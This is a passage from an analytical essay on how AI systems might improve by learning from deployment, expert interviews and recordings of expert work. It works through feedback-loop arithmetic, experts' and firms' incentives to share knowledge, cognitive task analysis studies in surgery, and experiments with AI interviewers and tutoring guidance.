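No real quantity becomes infinite. Insurers receive a limited number of claims a year, and once the system handles all of them, data arrives at a steady rate even if the system keeps improving.

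The size of a depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a system's error rate falls as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of cases it has learned from. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many cases. A claims model that wrongly decided 8 per cent of claims after 1,000 cases would need about 10,000 to reach 4 per cent, 100,000 to reach 2 per cent and a million to reach 1 per cent. The exponent is only an illustration, and each product's developer would have to measure its own. It is close to Wright's exponent for airframes and implies much faster improvement than the n^(−0.1) that Patel used as an example.

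If we define capability as one divided by the error rate, a is 0.3, and ab reaches 1 only if b is at least 3.3. A system that halved its errors would then have to attract ten times as much work. That seems unlikely for a product that many insurers already use, but it could happen for a while when a system becomes good enough for people to stop checking it. An insurer might have an adjuster review every decision while the error rate is 5 per cent but let the system settle small claims alone once it falls to 1 per cent, and use could then jump.

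Ageing data and late results would both slow the loop. If data lost value at 10 per cent per period, a system with ab = 0.5 would see its stock of data stop growing at D = 100, where losses equal new arrivals. If a claim's outcome is known only after six months, what the system learns today depends on how much work it did six months ago. With that delay, its data could not reach infinity at a finite date even if ab were above 1, though growth could still accelerate.

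All these calculations hold the learning algorithm fixed. Evidence of diminishing returns today counts against the idea that deployment could produce runaway progress without better algorithms. It does not refute Forethought's argument, because a better algorithm would get more capability from the same data.

### Why experts might sell what they know

The feedback loop depends on people and firms letting AI companies use their data, and they may have good reasons to refuse. An adjuster who teaches a model to do her job may be helping to eliminate that job. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Codifier's Curse" and argue that experts will teach the models anyway.

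In their model, the stock of knowledge that machines can use grows through ordinary research and through extraction from experts at work. Extraction adds βT, where T is the time experts spend on judgement and checking, and β is how efficiently digital systems capture that work. Whenever an expert corrects an AI model's mistake or scores its answer, she produces a training example. Her pay depends on her skill with unusual cases, but each one she resolves on record becomes less unusual for the next AI model.

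Experts as a group would do better to withhold their knowledge. Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If one expert refuses to sell her knowledge, another will sell instead, and the first loses her advantage without being paid.

For a rough sense of how strong this pressure can be, suppose 501 adjusters share a skill that will earn each of them an extra £100,000 over the rest of her career, and a company can automate the skill if any one of them sells it. Each adjuster thinks each colleague is 99 per cent likely to refuse. The chance that all 500 others refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so refusing is worth only about £660 to her. She should accept any higher offer, even though the group stands to lose about £50 million.

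The result depends on how many people have the skill. If only three adjusters had it, holding out would be worth about £98,000 to each. If only one had it, she would want the full £100,000. Catalini and colleagues assume that the relevant experience "is rarely unique to a single individual" and that experts cannot coordinate, because the market is global. A profession that bargained as a group could behave more like a single owner, provided its members could stop outsiders from selling the same skill.

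Even the sole owner of some knowledge can't charge more than it would cost the buyer to learn it another way. An AI company would not pay an adjuster £100,000 to learn which local plumber is vague about dates, since a few months of claims might reveal it. But a rival might need years of production to rediscover what a chipmaker knows about its own production process, so the chipmaker can ask for a great deal or refuse to sell.

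Much valuable knowledge is spread among employees but belongs in practice to their firm, so an individual expert may not get to decide whether to sell it. If she corrects drafts in her employer's software, the employer can keep the corrections and train a model on them, unless staff resist the recording or their contracts forbid it. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing public knowledge, such as scientific papers, from proprietary knowledge, such as a company's logs of difficult cases. An expert's knowledge can therefore reach her employer without reaching the AI company or other insurers. Their claim that automation of the expert class will proceed "inevitably" is persuasive for widely shared skills, but automation that needs knowledge controlled by one firm depends on what that firm decides.

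### Why firms might sell or license their data

Forethought thinks most firms will eventually agree to share. It argues that gathering the data would be quick if everyone cooperated. For each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give an AI system over 300 years of experience in that job. If a role requires skills that no other role does, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does it, which would take longer.

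In an office where claims take six months to settle, most claims filed during recording would still be open when it ended. Forethought's calculation is therefore more convincing for an AI meant to reach ordinary competence than for one meant to greatly outperform the people it learned from.

Companies commonly refuse to share their data for AI training because their competitors could use the resulting AI. AI suppliers therefore win business by promising never to train on customers' data. Forethought suggests two solutions. An AI company could buy a firm's data for more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares, because an AI trained on the data could create value across the whole economy. Or it could train an AI on the data under an exclusive licence, so that only that firm could use the AI.

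In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a firm that sells data loses a fraction ι of it, which can represent lost market power or privacy rules. If a claims file is worth £10 to an insurer and ι is 0.4, the insurer should sell for anything over £4. An exclusive licence brings ι close to zero, which makes a deal much easier.

Probably only a firm with unusual data could get the very high price. If twenty insurers hold similar archives and an AI company needs five, no insurer can demand the value of its whole business, because the AI company can buy from another. Ordinary insurers would be in the same position as the 501 adjusters and might sell quite cheaply. A firm with irreplaceable data could get a high price, but it would also have the best reason to wait for a higher one.

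Another drawback of exclusive licences, which Forethought accepts, is that AI would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. If twenty insurers of equal size each trained their own model, each model would have a twentieth of the cases. With errors falling as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of cases, each model's error rate would be about 2.5 times that of a pooled model. The loss would be smaller if most of what a model had to learn was specific to one insurer, since the other nineteen insurers' data would then add little.

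Forethought gives several reasons why firms may refuse even a good offer. Owners may simply want to run their own business, or doubt that the AI company will keep its promises, and employees may fight their replacement. The law could also delay some uses of customer data, though Forethought doubts the delay would last long. It expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm in an industry automates, its rivals will find it very hard to hold out. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

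The competitive argument is strong for insurers that sell nearly identical policies and compete on price. It is much weaker for a public hospital or a monopoly, because neither has a rival that could take its customers. Even in insurance, the pressure starts only after the first firm has lowered its costs by adopting AI. Forethought's year is therefore a guess about willing and competitive sectors, and it could be roughly right for them even if much of the economy took far longer.

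### Competition when use becomes training

If AI systems learn mainly from use, the companies that sell them will compete for experience as well as revenue. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects this to increase the advantage of being ahead, because the best model would attract more complicated work and more feedback, and so improve further.

If models learned from customers, companies would also want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June. Patel argues that such a delay would then mean losing four months of learning and giving a competitor with a worse model time to catch up. He adds that safety rules based on testing before release would make less sense for a model that changed every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

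How long a head start lasts depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose two equally good products get the same amount of use, but one started four months earlier. Suppose also that errors fall as n^(−0.3), where n is the amount of data from use. When the leader has eight months of data and the follower has four, the leader makes 19 per cent fewer errors. After the leader's fourth year, the gap is under 3 per cent. The lead lasts only if it has meanwhile brought in more customers or made existing ones reluctant to leave.

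*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models companies whose useful data grows with the amount of work their AI does and shrinks as users' requests change. In the model, several companies can coexist until feedback passes a certain strength, after which one takes the market. A small difference in quality could move many customers if the products are otherwise alike, so competition between suppliers could be unstable even where the total amount of AI work responds only weakly to quality.

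Patel expects it to become much harder for customers to switch suppliers. Today a programmer can easily start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. An AI that had learned a company's ways over several months would be more like an experienced employee, and changing supplier would mean training a new one from scratch. Suppliers could then earn high margins. But lock-in would help weaker suppliers as well as the leader keep their existing customers, so it might preserve several companies instead of giving one the whole market.

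Patel says businesses will see the danger but may accept it if the alternative is an AI that doesn't improve. Suppliers could offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, especially for difficult and valuable work, and could withhold their best models from those who refuse. This is close to data barter, and it gives firms a reason to share their data without an AI company having to buy it outright. It would also favour the supplier with the most money to spend on discounts.

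Large customers may have another advantage. AI chips work efficiently when they process many requests at once using the same model parameters. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of the hardware. A large insurer might generate enough work to justify its own version, while one person running a private version could face costs over a hundred times higher. The difference would largely disappear if a model could store what it learned about each customer in a small add-on while all customers shared the main parameters.

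### What happens to the next generation of experts

AI that takes over junior work can also reduce the supply of human expertise. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy of novices and experts. Novices observe the experts they work with while doing routine tasks, and accept lower wages in return for this training. When they become experts, their skill equals the best they have seen or the best idea they have had on their own, whichever is better. The economy grows because good methods spread and people discover new ones.

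A machine that does the routine tasks raises output straight away, but it also means that fewer novices work beside experts, so less tacit knowledge passes to the next generation. In Ide's model, moderate automation leaves slower growth, and very extensive automation ends in stagnation. He gives the loss of annual growth, in percentage points, as

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − s·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

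Here g is growth before automation, s is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. θ measures how widely experts differ in skill. People spend T years as novices and then T years as experts. Ide sets g at 2 per cent, x at 65 per cent, θ at 0.5 and T at 20.

Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks then lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. The loss is about 0.35 points at 30 per cent and 0.6 points at 50 per cent. To compare these losses with the immediate benefits, Ide uses other economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. In the 30 per cent case, output is 7 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been without automation. It falls below that baseline after about 35 years and is almost 20 per cent lower after a century. In the 5 per cent case, the early gain is 0.7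 per cent and the loss after a century is about 4 per cent.

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, not a formal calibration. The least well-supported number is probably x. He arrived at 65 per cent by averaging two estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubling the result on the assumption that spread within a country matters equally. With 30 per cent of tasks automated, the annual loss is 0.20 points if x is 50 per cent and 0.54 points if x is 80 per cent. Keeping x at 65 per cent but lowering θ to 0.28, a value from another study, reduces the loss to 0.1 points. The calculation also omits any new junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation, both of which could offset the loss.

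AI advisers could offset part of the damage by giving novices access to expertise they would otherwise have to gain through practice. But Ide shows that these advisers could also weaken the incentive to practise. In a later version of the model, the effect of automation can reverse if machines free enough of the best experts' time for them to run more projects and take on more juniors in total.

The model assumes that machines do routine work while people keep the expert judgement. If AI learned that judgement too, a shortage of trained adjusters would reduce output less, because AI could do their work. The shortage matters most if automation stalls when AI can replace juniors but not their managers. It would also build up over decades, whereas Forethought is discussing changes within a year. Employment figures for young workers can show whether firms are hiring fewer juniors, but they can't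 yet be used to measure any resulting loss of expertise.

A shortage of experts could also slow the improvement of AI systems that learn from their corrections. Catalini and colleagues model this as the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, new expertise depends on education raised to the power γ, multiplied by practice raised to the power 1 − γ, while existing expertise fades at a constant rate. If γ is 0.5 and people get half as much practice, the long-run stock of expertise falls by about 29 per cent. Realistic enough simulated practice could make up for some of the loss. Without it, an insurer that stopped training adjusters would have fewer people able to recognise a wrong decision about a leak. Its AI would then receive fewer useful corrections, which would matter unless it had already learned enough to do without them.

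## Experiments on interviewing experts

The obvious way to find out what an adjuster knows is to ask her. AI researchers built expert systems this way in the 1970s and 1980s. Specialists rarely knew how to program, so a "knowledge engineer" questioned them and turned their answers into rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring this knowledge among the important technical problems in building such systems.

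Some expert systems did well at diagnosing infections or configuring complicated equipment. But businesses mostly chose relational databases, which store facts in tables and were much easier to build and maintain. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page about the work of the computer scientist Tom Gruber, attributes this mainly to the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the difficulty of building systems that act on what experts know. A claims system would have needed a rule about tide marks, an exception for marks left by an earlier leak, and another for floors that someone had since replaced.

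Language models have removed part of the bottleneck, because they can apply loosely worded remarks that nobody has turned into formal logic. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes a case at Siemens in which two experts, one in simulation software and one in data visualisation, gave interviewers rules for an AI agent that produces charts. Assessors then compared the agent's code with that of a language model that could only look things up in documents. But a model can use only the rules that experts state, and getting experts to state them is as much of a problem as in 1977.

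### How a cognitive task analysis works

Cognitive task analysis is the most developed method for this. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer count more than a hundred versions in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019). Most follow the same steps, which would go roughly as follows in a claims office.

The analyst starts with documents, such as the policy wording, the manual and some closed files. She learns the vocabulary from these, so the adjuster doesn't have to spend the interview explaining what "escape of water" means. Next she watches the adjuster handle a few leak claims, preferably on video, and drafts lists of the steps and of the points where the adjuster had to choose.

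In the first interview, the analyst asks an open-ended question about how the adjuster deals with a leak from start to finish, and doesn't interrupt. The analyst then goes back over the account, or the video, and asks more specific questions, such as "What did you notice in that photograph?", "What would have made you refuse?" and "What would a new adjuster get wrong here?" An adjuster who said only "I check the photographs" may now add that she looks for several tide marks one above another, because a single burst tends to leave only one.

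The analyst repeats all this with other adjusters, merges their answers and sends them the result to correct. Some teams use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment over several rounds until they agree. The final protocol lists the steps in order and gives the cues, options and reasons for each decision.

Trained analysts need about 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008). The study's own analysis of a single medical procedure took about 30 hours.

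### Thinking aloud and recalling an incident

Analysts can question an expert about the task in front of her or about one she remembers. In a think-aloud session, she says what she is thinking as she works. In the critical decision method, she recalls an unusual incident, and the interviewer asks about each judgement she made.

Thinking aloud captures small details before the adjuster forgets them, but it only covers the work that comes in that day, which may be six dishwasher claims and nothing difficult. The critical decision method focuses on hard cases, which are probably the ones a model most needs, but hindsight can distort what the adjuster remembers. If she knows that a claim turned out to be fraudulent, she may remember being suspicious earlier than she was.

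Some work is also too demanding for experts to explain as they do it. Zehnder and colleagues warn that thinking aloud while reviving a newborn could overload the staff and harm their performance. They suggest using simulations, or playing back video from eye-tracking glasses to show doctors what they were looking at.

The critical decision method produced perhaps the best evidence that interviews can uncover something new. Zehnder and colleagues describe a study in which Crandall and others interviewed expert nurses in neonatal intensive care about how they had spotted early sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Of the cues the nurses had used in correct diagnoses, 36 per cent appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. These included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes", and they later went into textbooks.

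This was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since the nurses could describe it once asked. But the interviews could not establish how well each cue predicts sepsis. That would require records of babies who had "sick eyes" but turned out to be healthy.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgery is convenient for measuring how much experts omit because an operation has a fairly definite sequence of steps. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, and an analyst then used the video to question them about their decisions.

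The interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps and a list of 14 or 16 decision points (the paper gives both numbers). Sullivan and colleagues scored the filmed teaching against both lists.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

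All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and then interviewed them. They also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. On average, the experts' teaching left out 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. The experts explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

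When the interviewer simply asked them to recall the procedure, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44 per cent. Prompting raised this to 31, or 66 per cent, but the average expert still left out a third of the steps.

Interviewing several experts helps because they forget different things. If each described 66 per cent of the steps when prompted, and their omissions were unrelated, three together would cover 1 − 0.34³, or about 96 per cent. Without prompting, three would cover 82 per cent.

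Experts' omissions are probably related, and interviewing three people may not be enough. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, recorded and interviewed three surgeons for each of five skills, including stitching and splinting a hand. Only 30 to 48 per cent of the steps, depending on the skill, were mentioned by all three surgeons, and the average surgeon omitted 27 to 40 per cent. If the skill with the most agreement also had the fewest omissions, and every step came from at least one surgeon, then about three in ten of that skill's steps came from only one of the three. A fourth surgeon would probably have added more steps.

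*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared cognitive task analysis with plain recall and with recall aided by a simulation. Surgeons described how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. The comparison is useful because going through the motions might remind surgeons of steps they would otherwise leave out, even without an interviewer.

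### Steps that nobody can state

These studies are small. Three experts, often from one hospital, can show that omission happens, but not how common it is across surgery, let alone in claims offices. Sullivan and colleagues used one analyst, so they couldn't check whether another would have drawn up the same lists.

A deeper problem is that the lists used for scoring also came from interviews. In the colonoscopy study, the researchers scored three surgeons' teaching against a list of everything those same surgeons had said under questioning. The cricothyrotomy study improved on this by interviewing other surgeons for its list. But a step that no expert can put into words never gets onto either kind of list, so nobody counts it as missing. If a procedure really had 60 steps and surgeons could state only 46, more interviews would not reveal the other 14. An expert who described 31 steps would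 then score 67 per cent on the list while describing only 52 per cent of the procedure.

The studies could also overstate how much experts leave out. A good teacher may omit some detail to make things easier for a beginner, and Sullivan and colleagues added the second description, from memory, partly to guard against this. A surgeon may also leave out a step because their method doesn't include it. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, which draws on 64 interview transcripts, found that anaesthetists differed in how they interpreted and managed the same simulated case. An analyst who merges such accounts may mistake one sound method for an incomplete version of another.

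Omission scores are also a poor measure of what experts describe wrongly, because they count the steps an expert mentions without penalising her for adding steps she never takes.

Researchers can avoid these problems by ignoring the list and testing whether people who learn from the interviews do the job better. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. In the pooled results of the suitable randomised trials, trainees taught with material from cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge than conventionally taught trainees (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 higher on technique (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 1.36 puts the average trainee taught with this material above about 91 per cent of those taught conventionally.

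Effects this big are rare in education, and each of these two estimates rests on only four trials. Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias, partly because the original study plans were not available. A broader meta-analysis cited by Zehnder and colleagues found an effect of 0.87, which is still large. Only one of the 12 surgical studies reported results for patients. In that study, trainees inserting central venous lines caused no complications after the new training and two after the old, too few to prove that the new training was safer.

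The trials suggest that these interviews produce something useful. They can't show how much of the gain came from hidden expertise, because the new material was also better organised than ordinary teaching, with clear steps and marked decisions. Neither of the two studies that tested only medical students, who had little surgical experience, found a significant gain in technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience before they can use this kind of instruction. If so, the trainees may have been filling gaps in the protocol from their own practice, which a machine working from the protocol alone could not do.

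### AI interviewers

A language model can ask follow-up questions and hold many interviews at once without fatigue. Researchers have tested language models as interviewers mostly in software development, where an analyst must find out what a client wants before anyone writes the program. This resembles interviewing an expert because clients leave a lot unsaid, but the client is describing a product they want, such as a booking system, rather than explaining a skill.

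In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had a chatbot based on GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews. The respondents, mostly computing students, each read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort and played its owner. With instructions only three sentences long, the chatbot fully drew out 61 per cent of the requirements in the descriptions and partly drew out another 13 per cent. Judging by students' ratings, it made interviewing mistakes about as often as trained student interviewers had in an earlier study.

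That is a respectable result for a fairly old model, but it has little to do with tacit knowledge, because a few minutes earlier the respondents had read everything they needed to say. Korn and colleagues also had no figure for how many of the requirements a human interviewer would have found.

GPT-3.5, an older model, did worse when trained on transcripts of 50 student interviews than when trained on only the ten best. Both versions did worse than chatbots that had written instructions and no such training.

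Models do less well when the respondent volunteers nothing. In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview a client, played by another language model, about 101 websites. The client revealed an unstated wish only when the interviewer asked about it. The best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 per cent of these wishes, and the other six uncovered between 8 and 19 per cent. None uncovered more than about 1 per cent of the wishes about visual style.

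The models did poorly partly because most of them stopped after four to eight of the twenty turns allowed, while the average website had about six hidden wishes. When Jin and colleagues let DeepSeek reason before each question, a larger share of its questions succeeded, but it asked half as many and its score dropped to 19 per cent. Using more turns was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.2 used almost all of its turns and found 13 per cent of the wishes.

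Newer models have replaced all seven, and some of these faults look easy to fix. For example, an interviewer that never asks about colours could be reminded to do so. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) proposes a system called OntoAgent, which chooses each question using a structured map of the concerns that experienced analysts cover. The map is a form of the preparation that analysts do in cognitive task analysis. It should help with topics that somebody has already thought of, but nobody would have put the nurses' "sick eyes" on such a map.

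Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge scattered across an organisation in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*. They ran 864 simulations in which an AI agent went from employee to employee to piece together a description of a data table. A language model played all the employees. Some knew facts about the table, while others knew none but had a rough idea of what their contacts in the firm knew. The agent achieved what the paper calls full-knowledge recall in 94.9 per cent of runs.

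The figure means much less than it appears to, because a run counted as a success if the agent's final report mentioned every column of the table, and the agent knew the column names at the start. When another model compared the agent's descriptions with the originals, they averaged 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. In simulated firms of 200 people, the agent reached the one employee who knew everything in only 14 per cent of runs, and usually assembled its account from the partial knowledge of others. Insurers might well want something like this to find out who in the office knows about the plumber's invoices. However, runs at that size of firm took an average of 36 rounds of questions, which real colleagues may be less willing to answer.

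In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) aimed directly at producing training data. They paired an expert in fiction with a questioner who knew enough to follow him but not enough to guess his answers. The questioner would change an assumption the expert had not mentioned and ask what followed. About three hours of conversation produced 20 samples of reasoning, which Zou and Xu compared with 20 that the expert wrote alone on the same topics. Zou and Xu were themselves the expert and the questioner, and three AI models judged the samples.

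The dialogues scored 4.8 out of 5 for natural reasoning, against 1.3 for the written samples. But the judges' instructions defined natural reasoning as showing hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which people show when they talk but remove when they write. It would have been fairer to compare the dialogues with recordings of the expert talking alone. The two methods tied at about 2.9 on making unstated premises explicit, the measure closest to what we want from an interview. The written samples packed in more information. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given credit for jargon that only named a premise. They did not train a model on either set in this paper, so we don't know which would teach a model more.

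Studies with real workers have measured other things. *SparkMe* (2026) had an AI interview 70 professionals in seven occupations for up to 45 minutes each. It asked how they used AI tools, which is much easier to report than how they exercise judgement. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 43 of 66 respondents agreed that the AI had kept the interview on topic, and most found it clear and comfortable. The paper warns that AI-written summaries may leave out or alter details. It also advises against relying on such interviews alone when people need to discuss code, diagrams or screenshots in detail. Interviews about an adjuster's photographs would presumably have the same problem.

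The closest match to the claims office comes from Japan. ITmedia's *ベテランPMが辞めても失いたくない「暗黙知」を“生成AI面談”で残す 東京ガス系が実践したノウハウ継承術* describes how Tokyo Gas i-Net, Tokyo Gas's IT subsidiary, uses AI to interview veteran project managers before they retire. One system conducts the interview, and another looks for hints of tacit knowledge in the answers and suggests deeper questions. The supplier, Hitachi Solutions, says such interviews sometimes dry up after 15 or 20 minutes, but these managers talked for 50 to 60, which it attributes to questions about situations a project manager might really face. Junior managers can now have their project plans checked against what the veterans said. The longer interviews are a good sign, but the article gives no figures on whether the juniors' projects went better.

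### Cheaper, and perhaps more complete

AI almost certainly makes interviewing cheaper. Most of the cost of a cognitive task analysis is the analyst's time, and software can now ask the questions, transcribe the answers and draft the protocol. Experts still have to give their time, but much less of it than the analyst. *SparkMe* paid its professionals $20 to $30 an hour, so all 70 interviews would have cost under $1,600 in fees.

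The saving may matter less to AI companies than expected. Covering 1,000 occupations, each with 100 hours of distinct expertise, would cost $300 million if each hour of expertise took a human analyst 30 hours to capture at $100 an hour. A large AI company could pay that, so if interviews could capture most of what experts know, cost would not have stopped these companies from doing them. Cheap interviews make more difference to a firm like Tokyo Gas i-Net, which wants to keep what its own staff know and would hesitate to hire an analyst for months.

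Whether AI also makes interviews more complete depends on why the knowledge was missing. If one adjuster forgets to mention something and another remembers, an insurer gains by interviewing all forty of its adjusters instead of three. If each expert had a 44 per cent chance of mentioning each step, the recall rate in the cricothyrotomy study, and their omissions were unrelated, ten unprompted interviews would cover more than 99 per cent of the steps. But a step that each expert had only a 5 per cent chance of mentioning would still be missing from all ten interviews 60 per cent of the time. And if no adjuster can describe how a rotten floorboard feels underfoot, interviewing more of them won't capture that knowledge.

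AI interviewers can also make an account look more complete than it is. In one of Korn and colleagues' interviews, the respondent did not know how a booking should work and asked the chatbot for help, so it wrote a scenario for her to consider. That helps a client, but if an adjuster can't explain why she distrusts a photograph, the model might offer a sensible reason drawn from its training data, and she might agree to it. The protocol would then record the model's guess as the expert's reason.

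Researchers can't learn outcomes from an expert who never learned them herself. An adjuster who has been too generous for twenty years without finding out can explain her method as fluently as a good adjuster can, and forty colleagues with the same habit would endorse it.

An insurer could test how much the interviews helped by comparing a model that has the finished protocol with the same model without it, using closed claims where someone later lifted the floor. A third version could learn from the adjusters' past decisions instead of their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes a similar comparison between interview-based guidance and guidance that a language model inferred from experts' behaviour.

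## Learning from recordings of expert work

An insurer can also give a model records of its adjusters' work instead of interviewing them. An adjuster may forget to mention that she calls the plumber before the householder, but the phone log will show the order of the calls. The model then has to infer her reason for that order, and the log may fit several explanations.

### Guidance inferred from 320 conversations

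*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by four researchers at the University of Minnesota, compares the two methods in mathematics tutoring. An earlier research team had assembled 700 online conversations between tutors and young schoolchildren. Each ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and the team asked expert teachers to write the reply they would have given instead. The team also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and reduced their answers to three steps, in which the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides what it is meant to achieve.

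The Minnesota researchers gave 320 of these conversations, with both replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. GPT-4o produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another try. It also wrote a three-step version, to match the one from the interviews, and a version based on no conversations.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

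For the second study, the researchers recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics, in five groups of 100. They kept the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Four groups each read one of the sets of guidance, and the fifth read none. Each person then replied to five mistakes. The researchers measured how far the novices' scores for usefulness and caring fell short of an expert's score for the same mistake.

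| Guidance | Gain in the model's replies over no guidance | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From 320 conversations, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From 320 conversations, any length | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight steps from the conversations worked better than the interview guidance in both studies. The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the steps, and the gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller. Novices who had the steps scored about as well as the experts.

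But the interviews were easy to beat, since in both studies they did no better than the list GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. On this task, what four experts could say about their method was about as useful as a general-purpose model's idea of good teaching.

The conversations also lost their advantage for novices when GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned into three steps, so the interviews may have done worse partly because of their format. The interview guidance lists about ten options under a heading such as "Determine the Strategy", which would suit a researcher classifying replies better than a beginner trying to write one.

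Most of the improvement was in tone, with caring accounting for about 60 per cent of the rise in the model's scores over the interview guidance. Usefulness rose by 0.17 points, which could be chance. Among the novices, the gap in caring was 0.82 points smaller than with the interview guidance, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant. The eight steps begin with acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies from novices who had read them opened with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with about 40 per cent from novices who had read the list written without conversations. Encouraging the child may well be a habit of good teachers, but in the interview guidance it is only one option among many.

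The researchers also tried general tips for tutors from two university websites. The model's overall scores with these tips were not significantly different from those with the eight steps. The web tips did at least as well on caring, but the eight steps did better on usefulness, by 0.40 points against one set of tips and 0.60 against the other. So the model did seem to learn something about teaching mathematics from the conversations. A fairer comparison for the conversations might have been the interview guidance plus a page of web tips about encouragement.

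Another weakness is that a model, GPT-4o, did the main scoring. Eight people with tutoring experience checked 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which presumably matters more to whether a child learns. Scoring by xAI's Grok gave similar results, but both models could be biased towards warm phrases. GPT-4o scored even its own unguided replies within 0.04 points of the expert teachers' replies, so either the task was easy for it or it scored its own style too highly. No child answered any of the new replies, so the experiment can't show whether the guidance helped anyone learn.

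With one to three conversations, the model's replies scored higher than the novices' original replies but close to or below the experts'. With more conversations, they passed the experts' score and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the model had by then captured the core of the experts' tacit knowledge, but the scores might instead have levelled off because a short list of steps can hold only so much. Training the model on the conversations would change its parameters, so it could store patterns that neither people nor the model could write down as advice.

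The strength of the model matters too. Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model from early 2024, wrote lists that didn't improve its replies, and the interview guidance worked better than those lists. The main findings held for two Claude models from late 2025.

### What a support tool learned from the best agents

Customer support provides evidence from real work on a much larger scale. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American business software company. An AI tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, including whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers.

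Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because two trainers could run only a limited number of introductory sessions each week. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in each agent's results with the results of agents who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, and the agents who got the tool were already better than those who never did. Calculating the effect from when an agent's team first got access gave a larger increase in problems solved per hour, so managers' choice of stronger agents probably does not explain the gain.

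With the tool, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

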